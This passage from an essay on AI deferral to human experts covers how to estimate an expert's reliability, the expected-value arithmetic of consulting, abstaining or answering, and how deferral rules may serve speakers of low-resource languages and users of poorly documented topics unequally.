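| Nobody | | 0 | 0 |
| A passer-by | 5% | 0.2 | −1.1 |
| A librarian with time to look it up | 80% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
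| A specialist in medieval Sienese poetry | 95% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The librarian does better than the passer-by because of the documents. If those documents are online, the model could probably read them too, at a lower cost, so the system should try a search first. A person adds most when they have evidence that a search can't reach, such as an unscanned parish register or unwritten knowledge from experience.

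Low support in the training data doesn't show whether nobody knows a fact or many people know it but few have written about it. Nobody may know the name of Cecco's first teacher. A village's market day may appear just as rarely in the training text, but everyone in the village knows it. Both questions would get the same low support estimate, but asking a resident would help only with the second.

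A system therefore needs to estimate *h* for each person and type of question, as well as support. It could learn *h* from records of who answered which questions correctly. Such records are hard to collect for the rarest facts, and questions of judgment may have no agreed answer to check against.

### Who bears the cost of deferral

A deferral rule applied identically to every question can still defer much more often for some users than for others. In the multilingual test described earlier, OLMo-7B recalled 82% of the English facts but only 18% of the Arabic ones. A system that deferred exactly when this model would fail would defer on about one in five questions from English speakers and four in five from Arabic speakers. The gap is probably smaller in newer models, but people who ask about poorly documented places, or in languages with little text online, are still likely to face more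 deferrals.

Letting the model answer those questions isn't fair either. *When Not to Trust Language Models* warns that models probably have less reliable knowledge of minority groups and may fall back on stereotypes about them when uncertain. Users who get fewer deferrals may therefore get more false answers.

Consulting an expert may also be harder for these users, because few people have the necessary knowledge. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and saying nothing scores 0. An expert who is right 90% of the time then scores 0.8 on average, before subtracting a penalty for the effort of asking. If the penalty is 0.2, the system should consult the expert whenever the model is less than 80% likely to be right. If the only available expert is hard to reach and the penalty is 0.9, consulting them scores −0.1 on average, so the system should never do it. It should instead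 give the model's answer if that is at least 50% likely to be right, and otherwise say nothing.

If the model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, the rule would therefore send the first user's question to an expert but give the second user the model's answer. At 40%, the first user would still get an expert's answer, but the second would get no answer. The rule maximizes the average gain in both cases, but the second user gets worse service because experts on their subject are scarce.

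Deferring also takes up experts' time. If only a handful of people can answer questions about a small language, a widely used assistant could send them thousands of requests. The rule accounts for this time only if the developer includes it in *c*, and a developer who doesn't pay the experts may have little reason to include it. Publishing their answers, with their consent, would reduce repeated questions and give search tools and future models more text to draw on.
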